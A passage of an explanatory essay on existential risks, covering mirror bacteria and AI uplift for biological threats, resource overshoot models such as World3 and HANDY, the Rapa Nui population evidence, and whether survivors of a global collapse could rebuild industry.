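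Mirror bacteria might also have few natural enemies in soil and water. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not reproduce in them, many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them, and most natural antibiotics would probably not work. They would find less food than ordinary bacteria, but fewer of them would die. Adamala and colleagues fear that they could spread like an invasive species, evolve as they spread, and cause lethal infections in a substantial share of plant and animal species, including humans. Even a strain that never infected people could cause a famine by killing crops.

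### Doubts about the danger

Some scientists think the mismatch could also protect people. Experts at a British meeting in January 2025, summarised in the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), noted that many bacteria cause disease by interacting closely with the host's cells, for instance by invading them. They said reversed molecules might make this impossible. Nobody knows whether this protection would outweigh the bacteria's advantage in evading the immune system. But the experts thought even slight growth inside the body could be harmful, because the bacteria might take up oxygen, nutrients and space much as a cancer does.

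The British group expected some existing antibiotics to work. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says only a few could help, because most antibiotics are themselves handed. Either way, doctors could treat patients, but treating all the world's soils, crops and wild animals would be impossible.

Laboratory evidence indicates that mirror proteins escape parts of the immune system. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by the hosts of a scientific meeting in Singapore, acknowledges that it is an extrapolation to claim that whole mirror bacteria would overrun ecosystems. Scientists could not confirm this claim without making the bacteria. That uncertainty weakens any forecast of extinction, but it does little to justify building mirror bacteria, since chemists can already make useful mirror molecules without them.

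Most published estimates put mirror life at least a decade away. Two members of the *Science* group estimated 10 to 30 years in an article for Think Global Health, while participants at the British meeting leaned towards "at least decades" and questioned whether it was possible at all. Biologists would first have to learn to build an ordinary cell from scratch. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota came closer with "SpudCell", which they assembled from non-living chemicals. It copied its genome, grew and divided for a few generations, though it is neither a mirror cell nor fully alive.

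### Decisions by scientific bodies and funders

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave two universities nearly $4 million towards designing and building mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The European Union and China also funded such work. Ireland (2026) reported in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that, as of July 2026, no group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism.

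The British meeting in 2025 favoured international monitoring and guidelines to prevent self-replicating mirror organisms, but opposed a ban on all mirror research, which could stop work on new drugs. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and called for a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* described the risks of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to agree on red lines.

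The US government has made the firmest decision so far on mirror organisms. On 20 July 2026, its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) classed their creation as dangerous research and barred federal funding for it. The policy does not prohibit privately funded work, because doing so would take further legislation, and it generally does not restrict purely computational research. No binding international ban exists. Scientists disagree about how early in the research a ban should apply, because some steps towards a mirror cell are also steps towards new medicines.

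### Whether AI lowers the barrier

According to the Singapore article, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that an AI model more capable than any available today could considerably shorten the time needed to create mirror bacteria. For ordinary pathogens, the more immediate concern is that AI might help untrained people do laboratory work that once took years to learn.

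Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the other group, or about four people and five. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. When the researchers pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. AI clearly did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but the trial was too small to rule out that AI doubled their chances of success.

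Newer models may be more helpful. Anthropic said in the June 2026 system card (the safety report released with a model) for Mythos 5 that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI, in its February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex, treats that model as "High" in biological capability, a level defined by whether a model could help novices create known threats.

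The companies made these judgements themselves, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. For the risk of extinction, help for well-resourced groups seems to matter more, because a disease that could kill nearly everyone would be far harder to make than one that causes an ordinary epidemic.

### Keeping the last survivors out of reach

In 1918 the governor of American Samoa kept infected ships away, and the territory had no deaths from influenza. Nearby Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. A whole country can also keep a disease out if it acts in time, as New Zealand did for much of the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2019 Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, ranked island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics and put Australia first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland.

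This is a strong reply to the claim that a wildfire pandemic would kill everyone. The danger would be obvious, so islands could close their ports, and people elsewhere could stay at home while protected workers kept them supplied. Food for a separate refuge of a few thousand people would be easy to store, but protective equipment takes time to make, so governments would need to have it ready beforehand.

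A stealth pandemic, in which a virus spreads unnoticed for years, is harder to hide from because people would have to be isolated before they knew of any danger. Submarine crews return after a few months and Antarctic stations regularly change their staff, so neither would reliably avoid the virus. Peoples who live without outside contact might escape it, but they live in small groups. A purpose-built refuge could keep some people isolated at all times and quarantine newcomers for several years. Sewage monitoring would help more people, since a warning in the first months would give whole islands time to close their borders.

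Mirror bacteria could defeat all of these plans if they became established in soil, water and wild animals everywhere. High-grade air filters would keep nearly all of them out of a sealed shelter, but the people inside would also need clean water and food grown under cover. They could not wait for the epidemic to end, because the bacteria would persist without human hosts. Unless the survivors developed vaccines and resistant crops, they might have to live that way indefinitely. Mirror bacteria therefore seem the most plausible biological route to extinction, although the evidence that they could spread so widely is less direct than the evidence for other biological threats.

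## Running out of resources

Resource exhaustion would take decades to bring down a civilization, whereas a war or an epidemic could do so within months. It could begin while most people were still getting richer. Without anyone intending it, millions of people each use a little more than nature replaces, and for a long time nothing seems to go wrong. Using resources faster than they renew, so that consumption must later fall, is called overshoot.

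### How overshoot works

Imagine a fishery where the sea can hold at most 100,000 tonnes of fish. When few fish are left, they add little to the stock each year because there are few parents. When the sea is nearly full, they add little because food is short. A standard equation for this is

yearly growth = r × y × (1 − y/K),

where y is the current stock, K is the largest possible stock and r is the growth rate when fish are scarce. If r is 1, growth is fastest when the stock is at half its maximum, and it then comes to 25,000 tonnes a year.

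A fleet that lands 30,000 tonnes of fish a year is taking more than the stock can ever replace. Starting from a full stock, though, it could land that much every year for about ten years before the fish ran out, so the size of the catch would not show that the stock was shrinking. The fleet could take 20,000 tonnes a year indefinitely if it started with a full stock, but if it cut back to that level only after the stock had dropped below about 28,000 tonnes, it would still wipe out the fish. After an overshoot, people therefore have to live for a while on less than they could once have taken indefinitely.

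Forests, soil and groundwater renew, although soil and some groundwater may take centuries or longer. Using sunlight and wind today leaves no less for tomorrow. Minerals and fossil fuels do not renew on any timescale that would help a civilization, so no rate of mining can continue forever. People can recycle metals but not the coal they burn.

A fixed deposit runs out much sooner when demand grows. A mineral that would last 100 years at today's rate of use lasts only about 47 years if use grows by 3% a year. Finding a second deposit of the same size adds just 19 years.

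### World3 and the standard run

The 1972 bestseller *The Limits to Growth* applied this reasoning to the whole world. The Club of Rome, an international group concerned with humanity's long-term problems, commissioned it from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They built a computer model called World3 and used it to simulate the years 1900 to 2100 under twelve sets of assumptions.

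World3 has five connected sectors: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) describes two feedback loops that make population and capital grow exponentially. More people have more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later. Investment builds factories, which allow more investment. The other sectors hold growth back, because farmland is limited and farms and factories use up minerals and fuel.

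The best-known scenario is the "standard run", which continues the trends of the twentieth century. As the richest deposits run out, industry has to put more and more of its capital into extracting what remains. That leaves less for farming, health care, education and new factories. Industrial output falls, and then food production falls because farms depend on industrial supplies. Finally, the death rate rises and the population shrinks.

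The model overshoots instead of levelling off partly because the people in it react late. In the standard settings, pollution takes 20 years to cause harm, and parents take about as long to notice that their children are living longer and have fewer.

In the model, doubling the supply of non-renewable resources does not prevent the collapse. Industry grows for longer, until pollution brings it down, much as climate change might. Removing one limit lets the economy grow until it reaches the next. We would need measurements to tell which limit the real world would reach first. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026), a theoretical paper on planetary limits, does not rank resource failure against the failure to absorb waste.

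### Fifty years of data

None of the scenarios in the 1972 book turned downward before 2000, despite the common story that it wrongly predicted resources would be exhausted by 1990. Graham Turner compared the scenarios with real data in 2008, 2012 and 2014, and each time found that the standard run fitted best.

In *Update to limits to growth*, Herrington (2021) repeated the test with ten variables and a 2004 version of World3. The table shows how often each scenario was the closest fit. Ties count for every scenario involved, and two variables fitted none of the scenarios.

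| Scenario | Assumptions | Outcome in the model | Closest fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Historical trends continue | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
| Double resources | Twice the non-renewable resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Double resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | Decline from rising costs, without collapse | 7 |
| Stabilized world | The same technology, smaller families and a deliberate limit on industrial output | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

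Growth ends within about a decade in the two best-fitting scenarios, but only one leads to collapse. The test could not distinguish them well because they barely differ before 2020. Herrington warned that another year's data could change some of the counts.

Nebel and colleagues used a computer to adjust 35 of the model's settings to fit about fifty years of data as closely as possible. This reduced the total error by 18% compared with the standard run. In the new version, resource depletion causes collapse between 2024 and 2030. But it fitted the data on food, non-renewable resources and human welfare worse than the standard run did. Some of the new settings are also hard to believe. The delay before pollution does harm rose from 20 years to more than 110, and the share of working-age people in the labour force came out at 102%.

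Nebel and colleagues say the timing of the peak is unreliable because the resource and pollution sectors have the poorest data. They also point to recent falls in welfare and education and a rise in the death rate in 2020. COVID-19 could explain these changes at least as well as a limit to growth, and World3 does not model pandemics.

So the data are compatible with an approaching peak, but they are little help in predicting how steep the fall would be. World3's rules stay fixed even during a collapse, when people would surely change how they farm, trade and govern. Nebel and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from the curves after they turn down.

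### Prices and substitutes

Economists objected to World3 from the beginning. Robert Solow and Carl Kaysen complained that it had no prices. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives buyers a reason to use less of it, recycle it or switch to something else, and gives mining companies a reason to look for new deposits and work poorer ones. World3's standard run includes none of these responses, so its economy keeps demanding the same materials until it can no longer afford to extract them.

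Nitrogen fertilizer is a good example of substitution. Around 1900, European farmers relied heavily on nitrate from Chile for fertilizer, and some scientists feared a wheat famine when it ran out. Chemists then learned to make fertilizer from the nitrogen in air. Around 1990, Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the book, recognised that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the standard run had assumed.

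The *Limits* team replied that several of its scenarios include rapid innovation. The comprehensive technology scenario assumes progress of 4% a year and still ends in decline because the technology becomes too expensive. This is a fair answer to the charge that the team ignored technology, but it is less convincing as evidence about the future because the team also chose the costs.

Substitution has physical limits too. Crops need phosphorus, and no other element can replace it, although farmers can recover some from manure and sewage. Making nitrogen fertilizer from air takes a great deal of energy, and so does extracting metal from poor ore. With plenty of energy, a civilization could therefore replace or recycle most materials, but an energy shortage would make many of them scarce at once. The most important substitution is therefore replacing fossil fuels with sunlight, wind or nuclear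 power.

Prices also do little to protect things that nobody owns. A company that owns a copper mine may leave ore in the ground to sell later at a higher price. A fishing crew in open waters gains nothing by leaving fish for its rivals, and a farmer who pumps less groundwater may simply leave more for the neighbours. Renewable resources may therefore be in more danger than non-renewable ones. Pollution is usually free to the polluter, and governments often make the problem worse. Herrington cites an estimate that fossil-fuel subsidies, including indirect ones, amount to 6.4% of the world's economic output.

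Other critics doubted the model's reliability. World3 needs so many starting values and settings that choosing realistic ones for all of them is nearly impossible, according to Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues (2026) in *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects*. Small changes to some settings alter its results considerably. When Turner repeated the critics' changes, however, the model still produced overshoot and collapse. This general pattern seems more reliable than any specific date or value on its graphs.

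Avoiding the pattern might not require poverty. A recent review in *The Lancet Planetary Health*, summarised in ICREA's *50 years after the Limits to Growth report*, reported new data suggesting that everyone could have a decent standard of living with a fraction of today's resource use. It also found growing evidence that endless growth is incompatible with a healthy planet.

### HANDY: depletion and inequality

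*Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)* (Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay, 2014) presents a much smaller model than World3 and includes inequality, a cause of collapse that World3 leaves out. It adapts the equations biologists use for wolves and rabbits, with people as the predators and nature as the prey. Unlike wolves, people in the model can store what they take, and some take far more than others.

The model follows four quantities: the number of commoners C, the number of elites E, the state of nature N and the stored wealth W. In normal times, they change each year as follows:

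dC/dt = (b − m_C) × C

dE/dt = (b − m_E) × E

dN/dt = γN(λ − N) − δCN

dW/dt = δCN − sC − κsE

In the first two equations, b is the birth rate and m_C and m_E are the death rates of commoners and elites. In the third, as in the fishery, nature regrows towards a maximum λ at a speed set by γ, and each commoner depletes it at a rate δ. Only commoners extract, and what they extract goes into the store of wealth. Each commoner consumes an amount s from this store, and each member of the elite consumes κ times as much.

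When the store runs low, consumption falls in proportion and the death rate rises. In the typical settings, births each year equal 3% of the population, while deaths equal 1% when food is sufficient and up to 7% in a famine. A well-fed population therefore grows by 2% a year, and a starving one shrinks by up to 4%.

Motesharrei and colleagues first ran the model without elites. At the best rate of depletion, nature settles at half its maximum and supports the largest possible population. If each worker extracts 2.5 times as much, the population overshoots, swings up and down, and settles more than a third lower. At four times the best rate, it repeatedly booms and crashes, with nature recovering after each crash. At 5.5 times, population, nature and wealth all fall to zero. Stored wealth makes the fall worse because it lets the population keep growing after nature has begun to decline.

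They then took the society with the best rate of depletion and added a tiny elite whose members each consumed 100 times as much as a commoner. Almost nothing changed for about 500 years. Then the elite became large enough to drain the store, the commoners starved, and the elite starved after them because nobody was left to work. The population did not recover, even after nature had fully recovered.

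The equations explain the long delay. When the commoners' population is stable, they are slightly underfed, just enough for deaths to match births. The elites are never underfed until the store is almost empty, so they keep multiplying by 2% a year. However few there are at first, they must eventually consume more than the commoners can produce.

This collapse depends heavily on the assumptions that members of the elite never become commoners and never accept a smaller share. Badoual and colleagues report that a later model by Akhavan and Yorke let some of the elite become commoners, which could sometimes prevent the collapse. Motesharrei and colleagues also found a stable unequal society, but only after cutting the elite's consumption to ten times a commoner's and giving them less than a third of the commoners' birth rate.

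HANDY has no prices either. It combines forests, coal and sunlight into a single "nature", so people in the model cannot switch from one resource to another. It also assumes that the effects of technology cancel out. Motesharrei and colleagues defend this by arguing that efficiency often encourages use. When cars need less fuel, for example, people drive further and buy heavier cars. That may happen, but the extra use is unlikely to cancel every improvement exactly. They describe the model as a tool for thought experiments, and it seems best to treat it that way.

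Later versions address some of these gaps. Karpovich (2023), in *Ensemble Kalman Inverse Parameter Estimation for Human and Nature Dynamics Two*, estimated the parameters of an expanded model and projected that current policies may cause the world's population to collapse by 2200. Family planning, less inequality and, above all, a rapid expansion of renewable energy could prevent the collapse. Badoual and colleagues added a separate equation for non-renewable resources. In every steady state of their model where people survive, those resources have run out and society lives entirely on renewable ones.

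### What happened on Easter Island

Motesharrei and colleagues named Easter Island as a possible historical case of a society completely exhausting nature. The island, which its people call Rapa Nui, lies more than 1,900 kilometres from the nearest inhabited island. Polynesians settled it by about 1250 and carved its stone statues. According to the "ecocide" account, their numbers grew to about 15,000 while they cut down the forest, and only 10% to 20% of them survived the famine, war and cannibalism that followed in the 1600s. European visitors in the 1700s estimated the population at 1,500 to 3,000.

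Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, tested this account by sequencing the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains collectors had taken to Paris in the 1870s and 1930s. These islanders probably lived after the supposed crash but before the disasters of the 1860s.

In a small population, certain gene variants occur together more often than by chance, and the pattern fades over the generations. Geneticists can use this pattern to estimate how a population's size changed. On Rapa Nui, the estimate was lowest about 800 years before these islanders were born, which probably reflects the small group that settled the island. The estimate then rose steadily, with no sign of a crash in the 1600s.

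The researchers also checked whether the method could have missed a crash. They simulated many possible histories of the island's population and compared the resulting genomes with the real ones. Histories in which no more than half the population survived the 1600s did not match. In the best match, the population did not crash and grew slowly, by less than 0.3% a year. A smaller decline is harder to exclude, but the ecocide account requires a loss of at least 80%.

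A separate 2021 study, *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, combined radiocarbon dates with environmental evidence and also found that the population held up. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2020) had taken the opposite view in *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, but they wrote before the genomes were available. The genetic evidence seems strong enough to reject the traditional story of a great crash.

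The islanders did lose their forest, probably through a combination of their own cutting and the rats that came with the settlers. But they seem to have adapted to living without trees. Contact with outsiders nearly destroyed them. In the 1860s, Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the population, and smallpox then helped reduce it to about 110.

### Whether depletion could kill everyone

Resource depletion begins easily, and trade can spread shortages around the world. But it is much less likely to kill the last survivors, because demand for resources falls as people die. Fewer people catch fewer fish, pump less water and farm only the best land. Around 1800, about a billion people lived with very little fossil fuel. A depleted planet would probably support fewer, because soils and fisheries were often in better condition then and far more people knew how to farm by hand. Even a thousandth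 of the 1800 population would be a million people, far more than the species needs to survive.

The decline would also have to last for centuries. At HANDY's famine rate of 4% a year, a population of 8 billion would take about 350 years to fall to 5,000. Throughout that time, people would have to keep starving even as their numbers shrank and the land around them lay empty.

HANDY does produce total collapse, but largely because it is so simple. It has one population living on one stock, with no people elsewhere living on something else. Even its extinction of nature appears to come from the method of calculation. The equation multiplies both regrowth and depletion by N, the amount of nature left, so N can become extremely small but never quite zero, and it would eventually regrow. But Motesharrei and colleagues calculated the model in one-year steps, and a large workforce can remove everything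 that is left in a single step. This can be realistic for a fish species, which does not return once the last fish is dead, but it is a poor description of a whole planet's soil, rain and sunlight.

The Maya also declined without going extinct. Motesharrei and colleagues quote Jared Diamond's statement that between 90% and 99% of the Maya population disappeared after AD 800, but millions of Maya people live in Mexico and Central America today.

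The better argument for treating depletion as a threat to the species is that it makes other shocks harder to survive. A society that has used up its groundwater, soil and spare grain has less to fall back on when a war or a volcanic eruption ruins the harvest. The famine estimates for nuclear war, for example, are based on farming conditions in 2010, and worse soil or less irrigation would leave more people without food. Rapa Nui is a small example. Without wood for large canoes, its people gave up long voyages, so they had no way to leave when the slave ships and smallpox arrived.

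Researchers have hardly tested this argument with models. According to Badoual and colleagues, Patry and others found that small shocks do not much change HANDY's long-run outcomes, and argued that large ones are rare. But a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would be a large shock, and even a rare shock may well happen over many centuries. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* leaves out such shocks but acknowledges that they could suddenly lower the planet's limits.

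In terms of the three stages, depletion would mainly raise the chance that some other global catastrophe kills everyone. It is hard to say by how much. A loss of soil that cut the number of survivors from a billion to 100 million would make little difference to the species' chance of survival, but if the only survivors lived on one island, the same loss could kill them all.

Depletion could also matter after a collapse. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates possible futures and finds that even a civilization with modest resources may last through repeated collapses if its resources partly recover each time. Soil, forests and fish could partly recover within a few centuries, but the coal and oil that powered the first industrial revolution could not.

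## Whether a collapsed civilization could rebuild

A collapse ends a technological civilization only if industry never returns. It would be a terrible interruption if the survivors' descendants rebuilt industry after 500 years. Losing industry permanently would be an existential catastrophe even while people were still alive, and they would have no defense against a later asteroid or volcanic winter that could kill them all.

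80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* describes the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that extinction would be much worse than the deaths of 99% of humanity, because it would also prevent all future generations. On that view, much depends on whether the remaining 1% could rebuild.

### Surviving the first years

The survivors would first have to feed themselves. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied recovery from collapse in detail, expects goods in shops and warehouses to last some of them between one and ten years. In that time they would have to learn to farm, fish or hunt, which can be hard. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition slowly died after becoming stranded in the Arctic because they did not know how to hunt there, although the Inuit lived well in the same region. But between one and two billion people probably live by subsistence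 farming today, and most of them already have the skills.

Rodriguez also estimates how few people would have to survive for extinction to become likely. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same 8 million people were in 80 groups of 100,000, it would be about 45%. But a nuclear winter would hurt every group at once, so their fates would not be fully independent, and she acknowledges that this makes the true risk higher. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

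### The "one chance" argument

Fred Hoyle, a British astronomer, thought that no survivors could rebuild industry. In *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964), he argued that humanity had used up the physical resources needed to develop high technology, or soon would. "With coal gone, oil gone, high-grade metallic ores gone," he wrote, no species could develop it again, however competent it was (reprinted in Today in Science History's *One-Shot Quotes*). He believed the same was true of other planets, with only one chance on each.

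Survivors of a collapse might need industrial machines to get the coal and ore for rebuilding industry. Early miners dug both near the surface with hand tools. Much of what remains is deeper or poorer, and today's miners extract it with machines that only an industrial economy can make.

Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a book on rebuilding civilization from scratch, has examined whether a society could rebuild industry without fossil fuels. Smelting metal, making glass and cement, and synthesizing fertilizer all take a lot of heat, most of which now comes from fossil fuels. The first steam engines also wasted most of their fuel. In a passage reposted under the title *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), Dartnell wondered whether a society without easily mined coal would ever get to try such wasteful machines. Long Now's *How hard would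 it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes him as saying that industry could "maybe" arise without fossil fuels, but that it would be extremely difficult.

### Fuel and metal that would remain

Easily reached coal has not run out yet. In a second paper, on whether industry would return, Rodriguez points to the world's largest coal mine, North Antelope Rochelle in Wyoming. It produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain mined in 1850. It is a surface mine, so survivors could get at the coal without very advanced technology. They would still have to live nearby or transport the coal, and the mine holds less coal every year. A Happier World, a video channel that summarised the chapter on collapse in the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, concluded that 80 million survivors would find it incredibly hard to industrialize without accessible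 coal. It called this an extra reason to close coal plants quickly.

Charcoal could replace coal in many furnaces. It burns hotter, and people can keep making it as long as they replant the trees. Lall (2015), in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*, presents Brazil as the answer to Dartnell's question of whether a civilization could rebuild without fossil fuels. Brazilian ironworks use charcoal on a large scale.

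Replacing coal with wood would take a large but not impossible amount of land. If a hectare of managed woodland yields five tonnes of dry wood a year, matching the energy in the coal Britain mined in 1850 would take about 14 million hectares, slightly more than the area of England. Turning the wood into charcoal would at least double that area, because much of the wood's energy is lost. Britain could never have spared so much land, but the world has about 4 billion hectares of forest, and a small population would not need most of it for anything else. Cutting and hauling the wood would probably be harder than finding the land.

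Electricity might be easier. A generator is a magnet spinning inside a coil of wire, and civilians built floating generators from car alternators during the Bosnian War. Rodriguez reports that a traditional windmill fitted with a generator produced over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The average European uses about 40,000 in all forms of energy, so a modern standard of living would take a vast number of windmills, or large dams. In *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015), Dartnell imagines a society that goes from waterwheels to hydroelectric dams and travels by electric train and tram, although he doubts it could avoid burning fuel altogether.

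Hoyle's argument is weakest on metals. Mining moves metal from the ground to the cities without destroying it, and copper wire is far richer in copper than any ore. Survivors could melt down cars and buildings for a long time before they needed to smelt ore. In the 1980s a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap, and others have since done the same. Some materials would be harder to replace. Most of the easily reached volcanic sulphur is gone, for example, so survivors would have to make sulphuric acid from pyrite, which is a more complex process.

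### Knowledge and lost skills

Survivors would also know that industry is possible and have books about it. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 700,000 of them in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. Damp would ruin many of the books within decades, but those in very dry regions could last for centuries. A society that already understood germs, crop rotation and electromagnetism could skip much of its ancestors' trial and error.

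People can lose skills even with examples in front of them. Europeans largely stopped building in concrete after the fall of Rome and did not fully recover the technique until 1824, though the Pantheon's concrete dome was still standing. Rodriguez thinks survivors of a future collapse could avoid this because they would have books. But the Roman architect Vitruvius had described concrete in a book, and scribes kept copying it through the Middle Ages, so a written account is not always enough.

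Small populations are especially likely to lose skills. Most pupils end up slightly worse than their teachers, and a skill survives because a few do better. In a group of a few hundred people, a generation may have no such pupil. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich calls this the Tasmanian effect, and it would probably most harm skills that people learn by practice, such as surgery or toolmaking.

### Recovery after earlier collapses

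Populations have usually recovered after disasters, though sometimes very slowly. The Black Death killed between a quarter and half of all Europeans, and according to A Happier World the population took about two centuries to recover, with little lasting harm to technology or the economy. Hiroshima regained its population within about a decade of the atomic bombing. The city of Rome did not return to its peak ancient population until the 1930s, about 1,400 years after its decline.

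Jehn's *How long until recovery after collapse* reviews more systematic evidence, including a study by Riris and colleagues (2024) that combined radiocarbon dates from 16 earlier studies covering the last 30,000 years. More people leave more remains, so the number of dated remains from a period roughly indicates population. Most declines lasted between 100 and 500 years, and the longest lasted about 2,000. Societies that had suffered more frequent declines recovered faster. If this pattern holds, the present civilization may recover more slowly, because it has had hardly any declines.

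Rebuilding a complex society takes longer than recovering the population. Wand and Hoyer (2024) followed 23 regions from early farming to large pre-industrial states and found that the transition typically took about 2,500 years. It occurred independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that survivors who could farm would probably reach at least that stage again.

### Why a global collapse may be different

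Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) argues that many past collapses were good for ordinary people. Kemp calls a society a "Goliath" if a few people dominate the rest by controlling labour and energy. Many early states took a lot from farmers and gave little in return. People became taller and healthier after the Bronze Age collapses, according to *The people's history of collapse*, a review of the book. Farmers still had their fields and knew how to work them after their rulers were gone.

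The fall of Rome did much more harm, because many regions had come to depend on a large market in which each specialized in a few products. When the market disappeared, they had to reorganize what they produced and how. By that reasoning, a modern collapse would be worse still, because even farmers now may buy seed, fuel, fertilizer and spare parts from several continents, and most people in rich countries grow no food.

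Survivors of a global collapse would also have no outside help, only the ruins and books left behind. The people of Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan to rebuild. China cut the share of its workforce in farming from about 80% to 25% in only 50 years, but it could use technology and knowledge from countries that had already industrialized.

People trying to rebuild might also face a worse climate. Farming began after the last ice age, when the climate became warm and stable. Rodriguez now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did when she wrote her draft, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might stay high for hundreds of thousands of years.

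In his chapter on recovery in Routledge's *How Worlds Collapse*, Haydn Belfield considers permanent collapse unlikely but possible. He is more concerned that the political and ethical systems that dominate the recovered world could be much worse than today's.

### How long rebuilding might take

Jehn estimates that going from hunting and gathering to a modern economy would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. This assumes that conditions are favourable and every step succeeds. He is much less sure about the last step, industrialization, because it has arguably started only once, in Britain, and spread from there.

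Historians disagree about how much Britain's industrialization depended on luck. Song China had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery by the early twelfth century, and some historians believe that Song China or the Roman Empire could have industrialized with better luck. Others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. Survivors would probably industrialize again if several societies had come close before, but they might wait a very long time if Britain was a fluke.

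Rodriguez starts from a guess that the right conditions appear about 10,000 years after farming begins, then multiplies the speed by factors for surviving tools, knowledge, population and institutions. She thinks recovery would be 3 to 90 times faster than the first time and would take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 years on more pessimistic assumptions about Britain's luck. The largest factor by far, between 5 and 10, is for institutions and values, and she calls it very speculative. Without it, recovery could be anywhere from about half as fast as the first time to nine times as fast.

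Her odds of recovery fit a simple formula. If natural extinction has a constant chance μ per year and recovery takes τ years on average, also at a constant rate, then the chance that recovery comes first is

P = 1 / (1 + μτ).

If rebuilding takes 30,000 years on average, the chance of rebuilding before a natural extinction is 97% at an annual extinction rate of 1 in 870,000, the lowest rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered. The chance falls to about 74% at a rate of 1 in 87,000 and 32% at 1 in 14,000. If rebuilding takes 3,300 years on average, the chance is at least 81% at any of these rates. Rodriguez's headline range of 97% to 99.99% uses only the lowest rate.

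The formula assumes that industry always returns if people survive long enough, which Hoyle denied. If there were a 20% chance that he was right, the chance of recovery would be at most 80%, however low the extinction rate was. Rodriguez warns that her draft is rough and that some parts are probably substantially wrong.

### Ten simulated futures

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, by Celia Blanco, Jacob Haqq-Misra and George Profitiliotis, simulates collapse and recovery across ten imagined futures for humanity. The team simulated each future 200 times, with each run covering 1,000 years, partly to see how often a distant civilization would be detectable.

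Unlike World3 and HANDY, the model has no population. It follows only a level of technology, T, and a stock of resources, R, which starts at R₀. In each active year

T rises by r, and R falls by δ.

The civilization collapses when R reaches zero. Outside shocks can also cause a collapse in any year, with probability h, the hazard rate. After a collapse, the civilization keeps only a fraction of its technology, R drops to zero, and nothing changes for a set number of years. R then returns to a fixed fraction of R₀, the recovery fraction, and growth starts again.

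Seven of the ten simulated futures collapsed in every run, two never collapsed, and one, a technologically enhanced society, avoided collapse in about two-thirds of its runs. The civilizations were active 38% to 100% of the time. In the seven that always collapsed, changing the depletion rate and the recovery fraction usually made the most difference. The exception was "Sword of Damocles", a risky high-technology future in which outside hazards cause most of the collapses.

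Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answers as the simulation. In "Deus Ex Machina", a future of aggressive technological expansion, a stock of 900 used at 1.3 a year lasts about 692 years, and the simulated average was 689. After 70 idle years, 35% of the original stock returns and lasts until about year 1,004, just after the simulation ends. The team varied the inputs slightly between runs, so roughly half the runs should collapse a second time before the end, which matches the simulated average of about 1.5 collapses. The table compares other results with the same kind of estimate.

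| Future | Result | By arithmetic | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deus Ex Machina | Years to first collapse | 692 | 689 |
| Sword of Damocles | Years to first collapse | 200 | under 210 |
| Living with the Land | Share of time active | 38% | 38% |
| Ouroboros | Share of time active | 86% | 87% |
| Transhumanism | Runs without a collapse | 61% | about two-thirds |

The estimate for Sword of Damocles is just 1 divided by the yearly hazard of 0.005. The two futures that never collapse have no depletion and no hazard, so they cannot collapse under the model's rules.

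The outcomes therefore largely reflect the inputs, which the team derived from written descriptions of each future. The team says that its values for collapse and recovery "are not based on empirical observation". The finding about which inputs matter most also depends on how widely the team varied them. It tried depletion rates from 0.1 to 2.5 a year. At 0.1, even the smallest starting stock, 400, would last 4,000 years, so depletion could not cause the first collapse within the simulation.

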